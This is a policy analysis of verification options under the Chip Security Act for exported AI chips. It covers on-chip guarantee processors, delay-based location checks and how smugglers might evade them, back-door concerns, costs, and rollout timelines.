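A more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), would pair an AI chip with a second, "guarantee" processor that could let others verify what the chip had done and what it would do in future. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect the hardware. In principle, the processor could check a rule such as "no more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations for this customer" and report only whether the chip had complied, so the customer's data would never leave the device. The processor could also be set to block work that broke the rule.

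*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that developers could adapt existing work for some of the components, such as the open-source security hardware projects OpenTitan and Caliptra, and seL4, a small operating system core. The enclosure is more difficult, because engineers can check software and a chip's logical design with formal methods, but physical defenses are harder to verify this way, and existing ones may not be strong enough. Aarne and Petrie expect that high-stakes international uses may need a new design.

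Someone would also have to check that factories produced the devices as designed. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random one in every 1,000 in great detail. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this test would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. For 100 devices, the chance would be only about 10 percent, so Aarne and Petrie combine the test with on-site observers, controlled access to factories and independent testing of every guarantee processor.

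Their main concern is agreements between rival governments, which would each have to trust the hardware. BIS could start with less, because it might accept an American design that China would not. Foreign customers would still have to believe that the processor contained no hidden means of access. Chips already in use would lack the processor. If the processor could block work, it would resemble the kill switches that the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require.

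### How the Chip Security Act came to leave out use

The May 2025 bill would have required a study of chip use that covered the "feasibility, reliability, and effectiveness" of "workload verification methods", according to the text in AGORA. If Commerce then required such a method, it would have had to prioritize confidentiality.

The June 2026 text no longer names workload verification, and the result it requires concerns only diversion. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, no chip moves, so a mechanism could satisfy the act without detecting the rental.

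It is unclear whether the version in the December 8 defense bill restores the study. If it does not, Commerce could still examine workload verification but would have no deadline.

### Can a rule name one technology for checking use?

A specified requirement for use that relies on methods on the chip has to wait until the technology matures. BIS could not sensibly require every chip to carry a workload classifier when researchers do not yet know which measurements it should rely on. It could perhaps specify a signed usage meter sooner, but the meter would record how much work a chip did and not whether the work was allowed. Requiring the meter too early could commit chip makers to building a device that measures the wrong thing.

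But a specified requirement could set out procedures instead of naming a chip feature. BIS could specify the documents an exporter must collect, the lists it must search and the format in which a cloud provider must report capacity. These procedures need no new hardware, and an inspector could confirm that a company had followed them. Their effectiveness would still be no higher than the "low" and "medium" ratings.

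### Can a rule define prohibited use well enough to measure it?

A performance-based requirement needs an agreed measure of what a company must detect, and the November rule provides one for rented capacity. BIS could require cloud providers to detect, for example, 95 percent of restricted companies that obtain more than 12 million TPP, and could test the providers with investigators who pose as customers and conceal a Chinese parent company. The measure may change, since BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how the rule adds up capacity as key issues for companies to address.

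No comparable measure exists for prohibited purposes. Some US controls depend on whether work supports weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but the same calculation may serve a vaccine laboratory or a weapons program. Officials would have to agree on examples of prohibited work before they could set a probability of detecting it, and the most useful examples might be secret.

A good detection rate would not be enough either, because prohibited jobs are probably rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 jobs are prohibited, and that a classifier detects 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 95 prohibited jobs and 999 lawful ones, so investigators would find nothing wrong with about 11 of every 12 flagged jobs. To reduce false alarms to the number of real detections, the classifier would have to flag fewer than one lawful job in 1,000. No one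 has shown that a classifier can do this when customers are trying to evade detection.

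## Which kind of requirement is harder to evade?

A smuggler can try to evade a verification rule by learning to defeat the required method or by buying from a seller who uses a weaker one. A specified requirement prevents the second but makes the first more rewarding, because a trick that works on one chip may work on every exported chip. A menu rule or a performance-based requirement can spread chips across several methods, which lets the smuggler choose which one to try to defeat.

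### A common target

If every covered chip had to answer timed messages, everyone who wanted to evade the rule would study the same system. Smugglers could share the cost of the research, or one of them could do the work and sell the result to the others.

The size of this problem depends on how easily others can copy the first success. Suppose finding a flaw in the firmware costs $20 million (an invented figure). That is $20,000 per chip if spread over 1,000 smuggled chips, but $200 per chip if spread over 100,000. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund values the roughly 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate at $5 billion to $7 billion, or about $36,000 to $50,000 each, so a smuggler would notice the added cost with 1,000 chips but not with 100,000.

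Stealing a chip's private key is different because each H100 has its own. A smuggler who extracts one key can impersonate only that chip and has to repeat the work for the next. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist whom Mulligan interviewed, says that the key is very small and sits on the chip, so removing it would take highly specialized tools. If extracting a key cost $20,000 per chip, that cost would fall much less with scale. A regulator who wants to name one technology should therefore prefer one that smugglers have to defeat chip by chip.

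Defenders also benefit when exporters all use the same method. Security researchers can concentrate on one design, whereas if exporters used five, each would probably get less scrutiny. The chip maker can also fix a flaw in every chip with one update, if the owners install it.

A performance-based requirement might not produce much variety. Only a handful of companies design these chips. If one of them offered free software that passed the government's test, most of its customers would probably use it, and smugglers would have a common target again.

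### Gathering at the weakest method

One argument against letting exporters choose their verification method is that they may choose a weak one. An honest exporter will usually choose the cheapest method that the rule accepts. An exporter that is indifferent to smuggling has a further reason to choose a weak method, because it may lose a customer if it finds a diversion. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, said that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. Newsroom America describes location signals as the toughest of the three methods that the Chip Security Act names, so an indifferent company would probably avoid them if it could choose.

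Smugglers can indirectly influence which method is used by choosing which sellers to approach and how to describe themselves. If Commerce used its power under the June 2026 amendment to vary the requirement by region and party, sellers could not pick the easiest check, but smugglers would have a reason to pose as low-risk buyers. For example, if approved cloud companies only had to attest to their inventories, a smuggler could set up a front cloud company, as in the second route in the CNAS model.

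The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes giving sellers a financial reason to improve chip security. One license exception caps how many chips a single company can receive in a year. BIS would lower that cap, except for chips with features that help detect smuggling or hinder misuse. Sellers could continue to offer less secure chips, but a smuggler could buy fewer of them under the exception. Someone would still have to measure how well each feature works, which is the same difficulty that arises with a performance-based requirement.

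### An illustrative example

The detection rates below are invented. In each case, smugglers attempt 100 diversions in a year.

| Rule | What happens | Diversions detected |
|---|---|---|
| One mandated method that detects 90% | Nobody has defeated it | 90 |
| The same mandated method | Every smuggler knows how to defeat it | 0 |
| Menu of a 90% method and a 50% method | Smugglers split evenly between them | 70 |
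| The same menu | All smugglers choose the 50% method | 50 |
| Performance floor of 80% | Smugglers choose the weakest method that passes | At least 80 |
| Two layered methods, at 70% and 60% | The methods fail independently | 88 |
| The same two methods | The second catches none of what the first misses | 70 |

The menu includes the 90 percent method but achieves only 50 percent detection, because the smugglers can choose the weaker method. A performance floor of 80 percent excludes that weaker method. Only the 90 percent method currently meets the floor, but the rule guarantees only 80 percent detection, since a cheaper method that just passes may appear later.

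Over five years, the mandated method has to keep working for about two years and nine months to detect more diversions than the menu does at its worst, and for almost four and a half years to exceed the 80 percent floor.

That second comparison makes the floor look better than it is, because it assumes that nobody ever defeats a method that has passed. If someone did, smugglers would move to sellers who used that method, and detection could fall to zero there too. How well the floor works therefore depends on retesting. If BIS tested each method every year against people trying to beat it, a defeated method might stay approved for a year. If BIS tested each method only once, the floor would eventually work like a menu with a bad option, because a defeated method would stay approved.

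A specified requirement can also be fixed after someone finds a way to evade it, but perhaps more slowly than a performance-based one. A firmware update might fix a flaw within weeks, but replacing the whole method would mean changing the rule. The June amendment gives Commerce up to two years after an assessment to require an enhancement.

Using a variety of verification methods protects chips already abroad better than it protects new sales. If 900,000 exported chips rely on one method, defeating it leaves all of them unchecked. If they are split equally among three methods, defeating one leaves 600,000 still covered. A smuggler planning a new purchase can still look for a seller who uses the defeated method, but someone whose chips already use another method may not be able to switch without attracting attention.

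### When two checks fail together

Avellar and Grunewald recommend layering methods, which lets two mediocre ones do nearly as well as one very good one. In the table, the second method detects 18 of the 30 diversions that the first misses, and a smuggler has to evade both.

The result depends on the second method doing as well on the 30 hard cases as it does in general. If deceptions that defeat the first method often defeat the second, the second might detect only nine of the 30. The total would then be 79, just below the 80 percent floor. If the second method detected none of the 30, the total would stay at 70.

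Two different checks can share a weakness. A timed reply and an inspector's test of a chip's identity both rely on the chip's private key, so a stolen key might defeat both. An employee who controls access to the building may also control its cameras and network.

A performance-based requirement should therefore apply to the two methods combined. An exporter who measured them separately could calculate a combined detection rate of 88 percent when the true rate was 70, and only testing both methods on the same attempted diversions would reveal the difference. A specified requirement can also name two methods, but the regulator would then have to judge in advance whether they were likely to fail together.

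### Weaknesses of delay-based verification

O'Gara and colleagues divide attacks on delay-based verification into three groups: manipulating the timing, interfering with the landmark servers, and tampering with the chip. An owner can also avoid the check by keeping the chip offline. Researchers have published countermeasures for all of these, but most have drawbacks.

An owner who slows a chip's replies widens the area where the chip could be. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators treat a chip as being in a restricted country if a measurement cannot rule that out. IAPS proposes a fixed time limit, which has the same effect. Both approaches remove the benefit of delaying replies but produce the false alarms discussed earlier. IAPS acknowledges that it would be very difficult to tell whether a poor result was deliberate. Extreme delays are easier to interpret because, as Mulligan points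 out, a chip that could be anywhere on Earth will look suspicious.

O'Gara and colleagues are more concerned about replies that arrive faster than normal, because these make a chip seem closer than it is. An owner might achieve this with an unusually good private connection. Their main defense is to take many measurements from many landmarks, since it is hard to fake one location consistently to all of them. Records of the messages' routes can also reveal inconsistencies. Calculating the distance with the speed of light in a vacuum blocks this attack completely, but it also clears fewer of the chips that haven't moved.

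An attacker can make a landmark report false times by taking control of it, or disable it temporarily by flooding it with traffic. The unsigned design document described earlier recommends spreading landmarks across many providers and regions, running their measurement software in protected hardware, and combining the results with a formula that stays accurate when a fraction of the landmarks are compromised. Adding landmarks in high-risk regions also helps, but IAPS notes that it costs more and puts more servers within an adversary's reach.

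The risk of compromised landmark servers is an argument for some standardization. If each exporter built its own network under a performance-based rule, each might have only a few landmarks, and one compromised server could distort the results. Exporters who shared a network could afford more landmarks. BIS could set up or approve such a network without requiring every exporter to use it.

If someone tampers with a chip to extract its private key, landmarks will measure the distance to whatever device now holds the key. The first defense is to store keys where the chip's owner cannot read them. The fingerprints that Tee and Happel are developing might eventually replace the keys.

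Keeping a chip offline takes no technical skill. The remedies described earlier, a chip registry and a duty to report sales and retirements, work only if someone investigates when a chip stops responding. A performance test could check whether this happens by disconnecting some test chips without warning the exporter and recording how long it takes anyone to ask about them.

### Would a mandated mechanism create a back door?

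Luke O'Grady, of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, argues that the Chip Security Act could create a back door, a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal security. Chip makers sell the same products to American and allied customers, he writes, so an attacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism might obtain location data from chips in military or other government systems. The attacker might also use the mechanism to disrupt or disable the chips. Older chips could keep the flaw for years after their makers moved on to new designs. He compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access.

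Nvidia's objection is related but narrower. China's internet regulator summoned the company in 2025 to explain whether its H20 chips had back doors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. Nvidia denied that they did, and its chief security officer, David Reber, followed with a public statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argues against hardware kill switches and built-in controls that could disable chips remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. It lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the systems that use Nvidia chips, but many of these would fall outside the act, which covers only products designed or marketed for data centers. A program that a customer knowingly installs, and that only signs a random number, is also very different from the controls Nvidia describes.

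The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that delay-based verification needs no new hardware. Chips can already prove their identity to a remote computer, and a software update would extend that feature to location. It says the software would be transparent, under the owner's control, and unable to read the customer's data or slow the chip down. The group also says the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches.

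Both sides overstate what the bill says. One section of the Senate bill ordered a study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips, and the July 2025 House draft dropped the study. O'Grady concludes from that section that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch, but a study would not require them to install anything. The clause on kill switches is not a ban, though supporters such as FDD Action treat it as one.

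The claim that existing features are enough is also only partly right. IAPS says that current Nvidia and AMD chips probably have suitable security modules, but the scheme would still need a firmware update and a program to communicate with the landmarks. Either could contain a flaw, even if the hardware is unchanged. The risk is probably small if the program only signs and returns a number, but an independent reviewer would have to confirm that.

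According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the H100 appears to have protection against "roll-back", in which an owner reinstalls old firmware, perhaps to restore a known flaw. But the current protection is likely not secure enough, and new chips could be needed. Agreements between governments may require stronger security than a check on resellers would. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates software-based delay methods as feasible in the near term but finds that hardware-based versions with strong tamper resistance still need research.

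Supporters say that the owner would control the software. This protects an honest owner from outsiders, but in a smuggling case the owner may be the person the mechanism has to detect. A workable design would let the owner inspect the program and switch it off, but not read the private key or alter a signed reply. Switching it off would count as a failed check. This design would avoid a back door, but it again depends on someone following up when a chip stops replying.

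The worry about kill switches has some basis in research on location verification. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location checks could allow regulators to deactivate chips in countries under export controls. IAPS discusses disabling or slowing chips that cannot verify their location, and the design document raises a similar idea, but only for use after thorough testing. A law that requires location checks does not authorize any of this, but the checks would provide the information a later kill switch would need.

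A specified requirement is more vulnerable to the back-door objection if it names a program on the chip. Every exported chip would carry that program, and manufacturers might include it in domestic chips too for simplicity. An exporter who distrusted the program would have no alternative. A performance-based requirement would let that exporter use inspections instead, unless the required detection rate were so high that only chip-based methods could reach it.

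Whether a rule puts new code on the chip matters more than whether it is specified or performance-based. A specified requirement for on-site inspections would raise no concern about a back door in the chip, while a performance-based rule could lead companies to write their own location programs, some of which no outsider had examined. If a rule names a design, the government can publish that design and invite researchers to attack it before it becomes mandatory. Under a performance-based rule, BIS could get much of the same benefit by requiring an independent security review of any method that adds software or firmware to the chip.

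### Why an imperfect check can still be worthwhile

A method that sophisticated smugglers can evade may still stop others. IAPS considers three kinds of adversary. The first will not spend much and is very afraid of being caught, so even a weak check should deter it. The second will spend a lot but still wants to stay hidden, and would struggle to keep its false locations consistent all the time. The third does not care about being caught. A location check would not deter it, but building and running the deception would make an illicit data center more expensive. IAPS compares the method to an email spam filter, which is useful because it stops crude attempts, even if clever ones get through.

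Smuggling is also harder to hide at a large scale. In *The Chip Security Act: A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, concedes that software methods are easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they are a powerful and cheap deterrent because a large data center would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This argument is persuasive if each chip's location has to be faked separately, but much less so if one method can fake them all. A large deception also tends to involve more people, any of whom might reveal it. The same article supports a bill that would pay whistleblowers who report chip smuggling to BIS.

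How much deterrence a method provides also depends on what happens after it detects something. Suppose a smuggler makes $5 million on a shipment if the authorities take no action, and loses $20 million in penalties and lost business if they do. (These figures are also invented.) Smuggling stops paying once the chance of enforcement exceeds 20 percent:

> expected profit = $5 million × (1 − chance of enforcement) − $20 million × chance of enforcement

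A method that detects just over 20 percent of diversions is enough to make the average diverted shipment unprofitable, provided BIS acts on every detection. If BIS has the staff to act on only one detection in four, the method has to detect more than 80 percent.

A method that detects fewer diversions can therefore deter more smuggling if BIS acts on more of the detections. If a method detects half of all diversions and BIS acts every time, the smuggler loses an average of $7.5 million per shipment. If a method detects 90 percent but BIS acts on only one detection in ten, the smuggler still makes an average of $2.75 million per shipment. Neither result would deter a state-backed buyer that wants the chips at any price, but the buyer might get fewer chips, and get them later, if its brokers left the business.

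## What would each approach cost, and how soon could it start?

Delay-based verification looks cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and a network of landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The server figure matches an estimate in Transformer of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year. These estimates leave out costs that may be larger, such as following up failed checks and losing sales to customers who distrust the system.

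### The price of a signal check

Avellar and Grunewald cite the 2024 IAPS study for both figures, but the study's numbers are lower. IAPS expected to need at most several dozen servers, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. It called these numbers "extremely tentative". Fifty such servers would cost $75,000 to $150,000 to set up and $100,000 to $325,000 a year to run. IAPS thought the whole scheme, including the software, would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

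The gap exists partly because locating a chip precisely takes more servers than ruling out restricted countries. The design document cites an American study that used 450 landmarks to locate machines to within about 100 km. The difference in price per server is harder to explain, because Transformer doesn't break down its $25,000 figure.

The cost per chip depends on how many chips share the network. The table uses the higher landmark estimate and spreads $1 million of firmware work over five years. Its chip price of roughly $37,500 comes from a deal Mulligan describes, in which smugglers sent about 8,000 chips worth $300 million to Russia.

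| Exported chips in the scheme | Cost per chip per year | Share of a $37,500 chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $27 to $127 | 0.07% to 0.34% |
| 1 million | $2.70 to $12.70 | 0.007% to 0.034% |
| 3 million | $0.90 to $4.23 | 0.002% to 0.011% |

Even the highest of these figures is small compared with the price of the chip, but none includes the cost of staff to handle failed checks. Suppose the network checks a million chips every day and raises a false alarm in one check out of 1,000, the limit in the performance-based draft given earlier. If each of the 1,000 daily false alarms takes half an hour to resolve, the work would occupy about 91 full-time staff. At $240,000 a year each, a figure congressional budget analysts use for BIS employees, they would cost about $22 million, well above the highest estimate for the servers.

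Weekly checks would cut that to about $3 million. The actual cost could also be lower because one network fault might set off hundreds of alarms that could all be explained in a single phone call. Still, a rule's false alarm rate and checking schedule probably affect its cost more than server prices do.

### The price of a visit

Avellar and Grunewald call on-site inspections labor-intensive and costly but don't estimate the cost. A rough estimate is about $29,000 per visit, at the same BIS pay rate. It rests on invented assumptions that two inspectors each spend ten working days on a site, including preparation and the report, and that their travel costs $10,000 in total. The highest landmark budget, $12.5 million, would pay for about 430 such visits a year, and the lowest for about 85.

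The cost of a visit depends much more on the site than on the number of chips there, since inspectors test only a sample. A $29,000 visit costs about $3 per chip at a data center with 10,000 chips, but nearly $600 per chip at a company with 50. Inspections are therefore affordable for large data centers, including air-gapped ones that cannot use timed replies, but expensive for the small buyers that smugglers often use as cover.

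Inspectors don't have to travel for remote video checks, and random returns require no inspection visit. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that returns may also be cheaper for the owner, who doesn't have to host anyone. The stock of replacement chips they propose lending to owners would add a modest cost. If BIS recalled 1,000 chips a year and kept each for two weeks, about 40 would be away at any time, and replacements for them would cost about $1.5 million. Avellar and Grunewald also expect that the embassies receiving the chips would need a meaningful administrative investment.

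### What would the government spend?

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, published *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) on May 1. The office expected the March committee text to cost BIS $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The money would pay for the equivalent of ten full-time employees to finish the regulations, process license applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write the required reports.

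That is about $2 million a year, or roughly 1 percent of BIS's 2025 budget of $191 million. The estimate does not list running landmark servers or inspecting data centers among the new tasks. If all ten employees only did inspections, they could make about 125 of the visits described above a year. The estimate is therefore realistic only if companies or outside auditors do most of the checking.

BIS could not count on fines to cover the difference. The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to expose very few additional people to penalties and to change federal revenue by less than $500,000 over ten years.

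The office found that the bill's mandates would cost private companies less than $214 million a year. That figure is the legal threshold for reporting private mandates, not an estimate of what the bill would cost industry. The office does not count the conditions of an export license as a mandate, because nobody is entitled to a license. It counted only the cost to unlicensed companies, such as a warehouse operator, of answering Commerce's questions with information they already have. Firmware, landmarks, audits and lost sales could cost license holders far more than $214 million without changing the office's finding.

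BIS's staffing matters as much as its budget. S&P Global (2026) reported in April that staff shortages in export control had raised concerns about the competitiveness of American chip companies. BIS had also extended a compliance deadline for chip designers in allied countries until the end of the year. Avellar and Grunewald add that BIS relies on outdated technology. The document-checking software they propose would save labor later, but BIS would first have to pay for it and train people to use it.

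### Who would pay under each kind of rule?

Under Avellar and Grunewald's plan for delay-based verification, chip makers would write the firmware and set up the landmarks, and exporters or chip owners would start a check when BIS asked for one. A specified requirement for timed replies could divide the work the same way. Under a performance-based requirement, companies would take over some of the design work from BIS, and BIS would then judge the results.

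| Who | Specified requirement for timed replies | Performance-based requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Large chip designer | Writes firmware and spreads the cost over many chips | Develops a method and pays to test it |
| Small chip designer | Pays a similar amount for firmware but has fewer chips to spread it over | Can buy a tested method or use audits |
| Server builder | Ships servers with the right software installed | May have to arrange checks for its customers |
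| Cloud company | Lets landmark traffic through its firewall and explains failures | Can use its inventory system if it passes the test |
| Foreign customer | Does the same work as a cloud company, often with fewer staff | Can look for a supplier whose checks it accepts |
| BIS | Writes and updates the technical standard | Writes the test and reviews each method |

A $1 million firmware project adds $1 to the cost of each chip for a designer that exports a million of them, and $200 for one that exports 5,000. Even $200 is a small fraction of the price of a $37,500 chip, so it wouldn't ruin the small designer. Testing could be a larger burden. If it cost $2 million (an invented figure) to show that a new method detects enough diversions, the small designer would pay another $400 per chip, unless it could use a method that someone else had already tested.

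A menu rule avoids that expense by accepting the listed methods without a new test for each company. It is probably the cheapest approach for BIS to start and for companies with good records to follow. A large cloud company that already tracks every server could attest to its inventory at little extra cost. Part of the savings comes from not measuring whether the methods work, so smuggling may go undetected and harm the public.

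Foreign customers could bear the burden of whichever rule Commerce chose, because exporters can raise prices or require cooperation in sales contracts. The June amendment (Huizenga, 2026) might offset some of this burden by having Commerce develop incentives for the whole industry to adopt the mechanisms, but it does not specify the incentives.

### Duplicated work and dependence on one supplier

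Large companies may already have partial systems for tracking their chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two sources said that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses similar technology to track its in-house AI chips across its data centers and protect them from theft. A performance-based requirement could let Alphabet keep that system if it passed the test, whereas a specified requirement might force it to install a second system that did the same job.

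Separate systems cost more in total. If three chip designers each ran 100 to 500 landmarks at Transformer's price, they would together pay $7.5 million to $37.5 million a year, compared with $2.5 million to $12.5 million for a shared network. They would also write similar software three times, and a cloud company with chips from all three would have to support three sets of firewall rules and alarms. Renting servers from cloud providers, as the design document proposes, would make each network cheaper to build, but the designers would still duplicate the software.

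Some variety in verification systems may be worth the extra cost. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* points out that chips differ in how precise a location they need and in how much power, speed and money their makers can give up to find it. This supports separate rules for phones, cars and data centers more strongly than it supports separate systems within a data center, where the chips are much more alike.

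A specified requirement solves the duplication problem but can make everyone depend on one supplier. If the rule named a particular company's tracking service, that company could raise its prices and would have little reason to improve the service. BIS would have to change the rule to replace it. BIS could avoid most of these problems by specifying how chips and landmarks exchange messages and letting any qualified company run the servers. Shared communication standards similarly let mobile phones from different makers use the same network.

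Tracking companies have a commercial interest in this choice. In June 2026, six of them wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Chip Security Act (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). One was GeoComply, which checks users' locations for companies such as Amazon Prime Video, FanDuel and the BBC, and says its technology is on more than 200 million devices. In a paper four months earlier, GeoComply and the American Security Fund had urged Congress to pass the bill and predicted that location verification would probably become the main way of monitoring chips under it. GeoComply understands the problem well, but it would probably gain from a rule that required its kind of product, so Commerce shouldn't leave the wording of a technical standard to it, any more than to Nvidia.

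### Would foreign customers buy fewer chips?

A small loss of sales would cost the industry more than the whole landmark network. Selling a million chips at $37,500 each brings in $37.5 billion. Losing 1 percent of those sales would reduce revenue by $375 million, which is 30 times the highest cost estimate for the landmark servers. The effect on sales is therefore the most important number in the cost comparison, but it has the least evidence behind it.

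The Semiconductor Industry Association, which opposes the Chip Security Act, warns in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill's features could undermine global trust in American chips. DQI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, also opposed, accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but argues that a government mandate would give the impression of growing US control over American AI technology. On this view, buyers might welcome a verification program sold as a product but object to the same program if the law required it.

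The main example is from 2025, when China questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in its chips. Transformer reports that proposals for tracking exported chips appear to have fueled the Chinese authorities' concerns. It also suggests that Nvidia sees back doors and tracking as the same commercial problem, since either can make foreign customers trust the company less.

This example is weak evidence about other buyers. China is the main target of the controls, and it wants its companies to rely less on American chips anyway. A cloud company in Malaysia or the Gulf has different interests. The questioning also came before any tracking requirement existed, so the proposal alone was apparently enough to cause suspicion, which might remain even if the bill were dropped. The example does matter for chips that BIS now licenses for sale to China, because buyers there might refuse a chip that responds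 to an American server.

Buyers who want to avoid location checks also need another supplier. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, as saying that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap will grow to 17 times by 2027. FDD Action supports the bill, and customers consider more than raw power when they choose chips. But if the gap is anywhere near that large, a company training advanced models would lose a lot of computing power by switching to Huawei. Customers with less demanding work could switch more easily.

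Supporters argue that verification could increase sales. In their June letter, the six tracking companies predicted "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets. Perlo reports supporters' claim that American companies could then sell to countries like Malaysia and Indonesia without fear that the chips would end up in China. Mulligan makes a similar argument about "swing states", which have good relations with both Washington and Beijing. IAPS suggests that better technology could reduce the need for bans or license requirements that cover whole countries.

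The argument depends on BIS giving weight to the checks when it reviews license applications. Otherwise, a company could pay to install every recommended check and still wait months for a license. The benefit would be more credible if BIS promised in advance to review applications faster for exporters that met a stated standard.

A performance-based requirement might also reassure customers who distrust software on their chips, because it would allow inspections instead, although some would mind an American inspector in the server room more than a timed message. Neither side has published a survey of buyers or an estimate of how many would leave.

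### Is delay-based verification feasible at scale?

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group TechNet and other associations sent the House Foreign Affairs Committee a letter about the bill. According to Transformer, they called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to lead a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before Congress legislated. They warned that the bill could "come at too great a cost" but gave no dollar figure.

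The Semiconductor Industry Association went further on March 3, 2026, when its president, John Neuffer, said in a public statement that the group could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". This objection applies most strongly to a rule that requires timed replies from every chip, and much less to one that also accepts audits and attestations, both of which were already in the July 2025 draft.

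Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the act, is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. In 2025 he told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent technical experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

In November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could implement the act's requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". He also said they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests to confirm his account. Newsroom America reports that Foster had not asked the representatives why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily.

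Foster is a supporter describing private conversations, so his account doesn't settle the dispute. But it is plausible, because Nvidia had already said publicly that sending location information from its chips was technically feasible. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that a small team of general software engineers built the H100 prototype in a few weeks with widely available software. James Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told Mulligan he didn't think the update would be much work for Nvidia.

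The trade associations are asking for a system that works for a million chips in dozens of countries and withstands people trying to cheat it, which is harder to build than a prototype. Even if Foster is right that Nvidia can write the software, the system could still raise too many false alarms.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls the associations' position a Catch-22, because the associations want proof that the technology works at global scale before anyone may deploy it at that scale. A staged rollout would avoid this problem. Commerce could require checks on 10,000 chips in Malaysia and Singapore, publish the share that passed, and extend the requirement only if the results were good enough. The associations could reasonably ask for such a trial, but they have less reason to insist that it come before any law.

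By December 2026, Nvidia no longer disputed that smuggling happens. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he planned a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced chip would need a license to operate and would have to present it before connecting. Companies worried about where location checks might lead will probably cite that plan.

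### How soon could checks begin?

IAPS has estimated that a firmware-based system could take as little as six months, according to Transformer. Chip owners would still have to install the update and open their firewalls. A major change to a chip's design usually takes two to three years, and it protects only chips sold after it is finished.

The following example assumes that a million covered chips are already abroad, that companies export another 500,000 each year, and that none go out of use. It also assumes that the firmware is ready after six months and the new hardware after two and a half years.

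| Approach | Share of chips covered after one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware redesign, new chips only | 0% | 25% |
| Firmware, new chips only | 17% | 58% |
| Firmware, with 80% of older chips updated | 83% | 92% |

Updating older chips makes the largest difference in the first year. A redesign might resist tampering much better, but waiting for one would leave three-quarters of the chips unchecked after four years. Policy could also change before a company finished its redesign. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that location verification makes sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that it might not care for much longer.

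Writing the rule may take longer than writing the software. Onni Aarne says in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that much of the technology for verifying what chips do already exists, but nobody has standardized it, and governments cannot mandate it without precise standards. A standard for timed replies would have to specify at least the message format, the speed used to calculate distance, the placement of landmarks and how many failed attempts trigger an alarm. Chip makers could start work on a draft, but they might have to redo some of it.

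With a performance-based requirement, BIS would instead write a test and then review each company's method. Suppose writing either the standard or the test takes a year. If Nvidia then needs six months to finish its firmware under the specified requirement, checks would begin after 18 months. Under the performance-based requirement, companies would develop their methods while BIS writes the test. If each review takes three months, BIS would approve the first methods after 15 months. But if ten companies apply and BIS can handle only two reviews at a time, the last two would wait until month 27.

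These times are invented, but the pattern is likely to hold. A performance-based requirement lets the best-prepared companies start earlier but can leave others in a queue, especially since BIS is short of staff. Companies near the back of the queue could use a method that BIS had already approved. Accredited laboratories could also do the reviews, once BIS had a system for accrediting them. The rule would have to say whether a company could keep exporting while it waited for approval. Allowing exports would let a slow applicant escape the requirement for months, while forbidding them would mean that BIS's backlog stopped lawful sales.

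Audits and attestations need no new firmware or chips, so they could start first under a menu rule. A large cloud company could submit its first inventory within weeks of a final rule. Widespread inspections would take longer because BIS would have to hire or accredit inspectors. Commerce could accept audits at first and add timed replies when the firmware was ready, if the rule set a date for the change.

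### What could be applied to chips already abroad?

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that a firmware update should make it possible to locate Nvidia chips already overseas. This is technically plausible for chips with the right security features, including the H100. But a chip in an illicit data center is unlikely to receive the update, because its owner would have to install it. The act also does not automatically cover chips already abroad.

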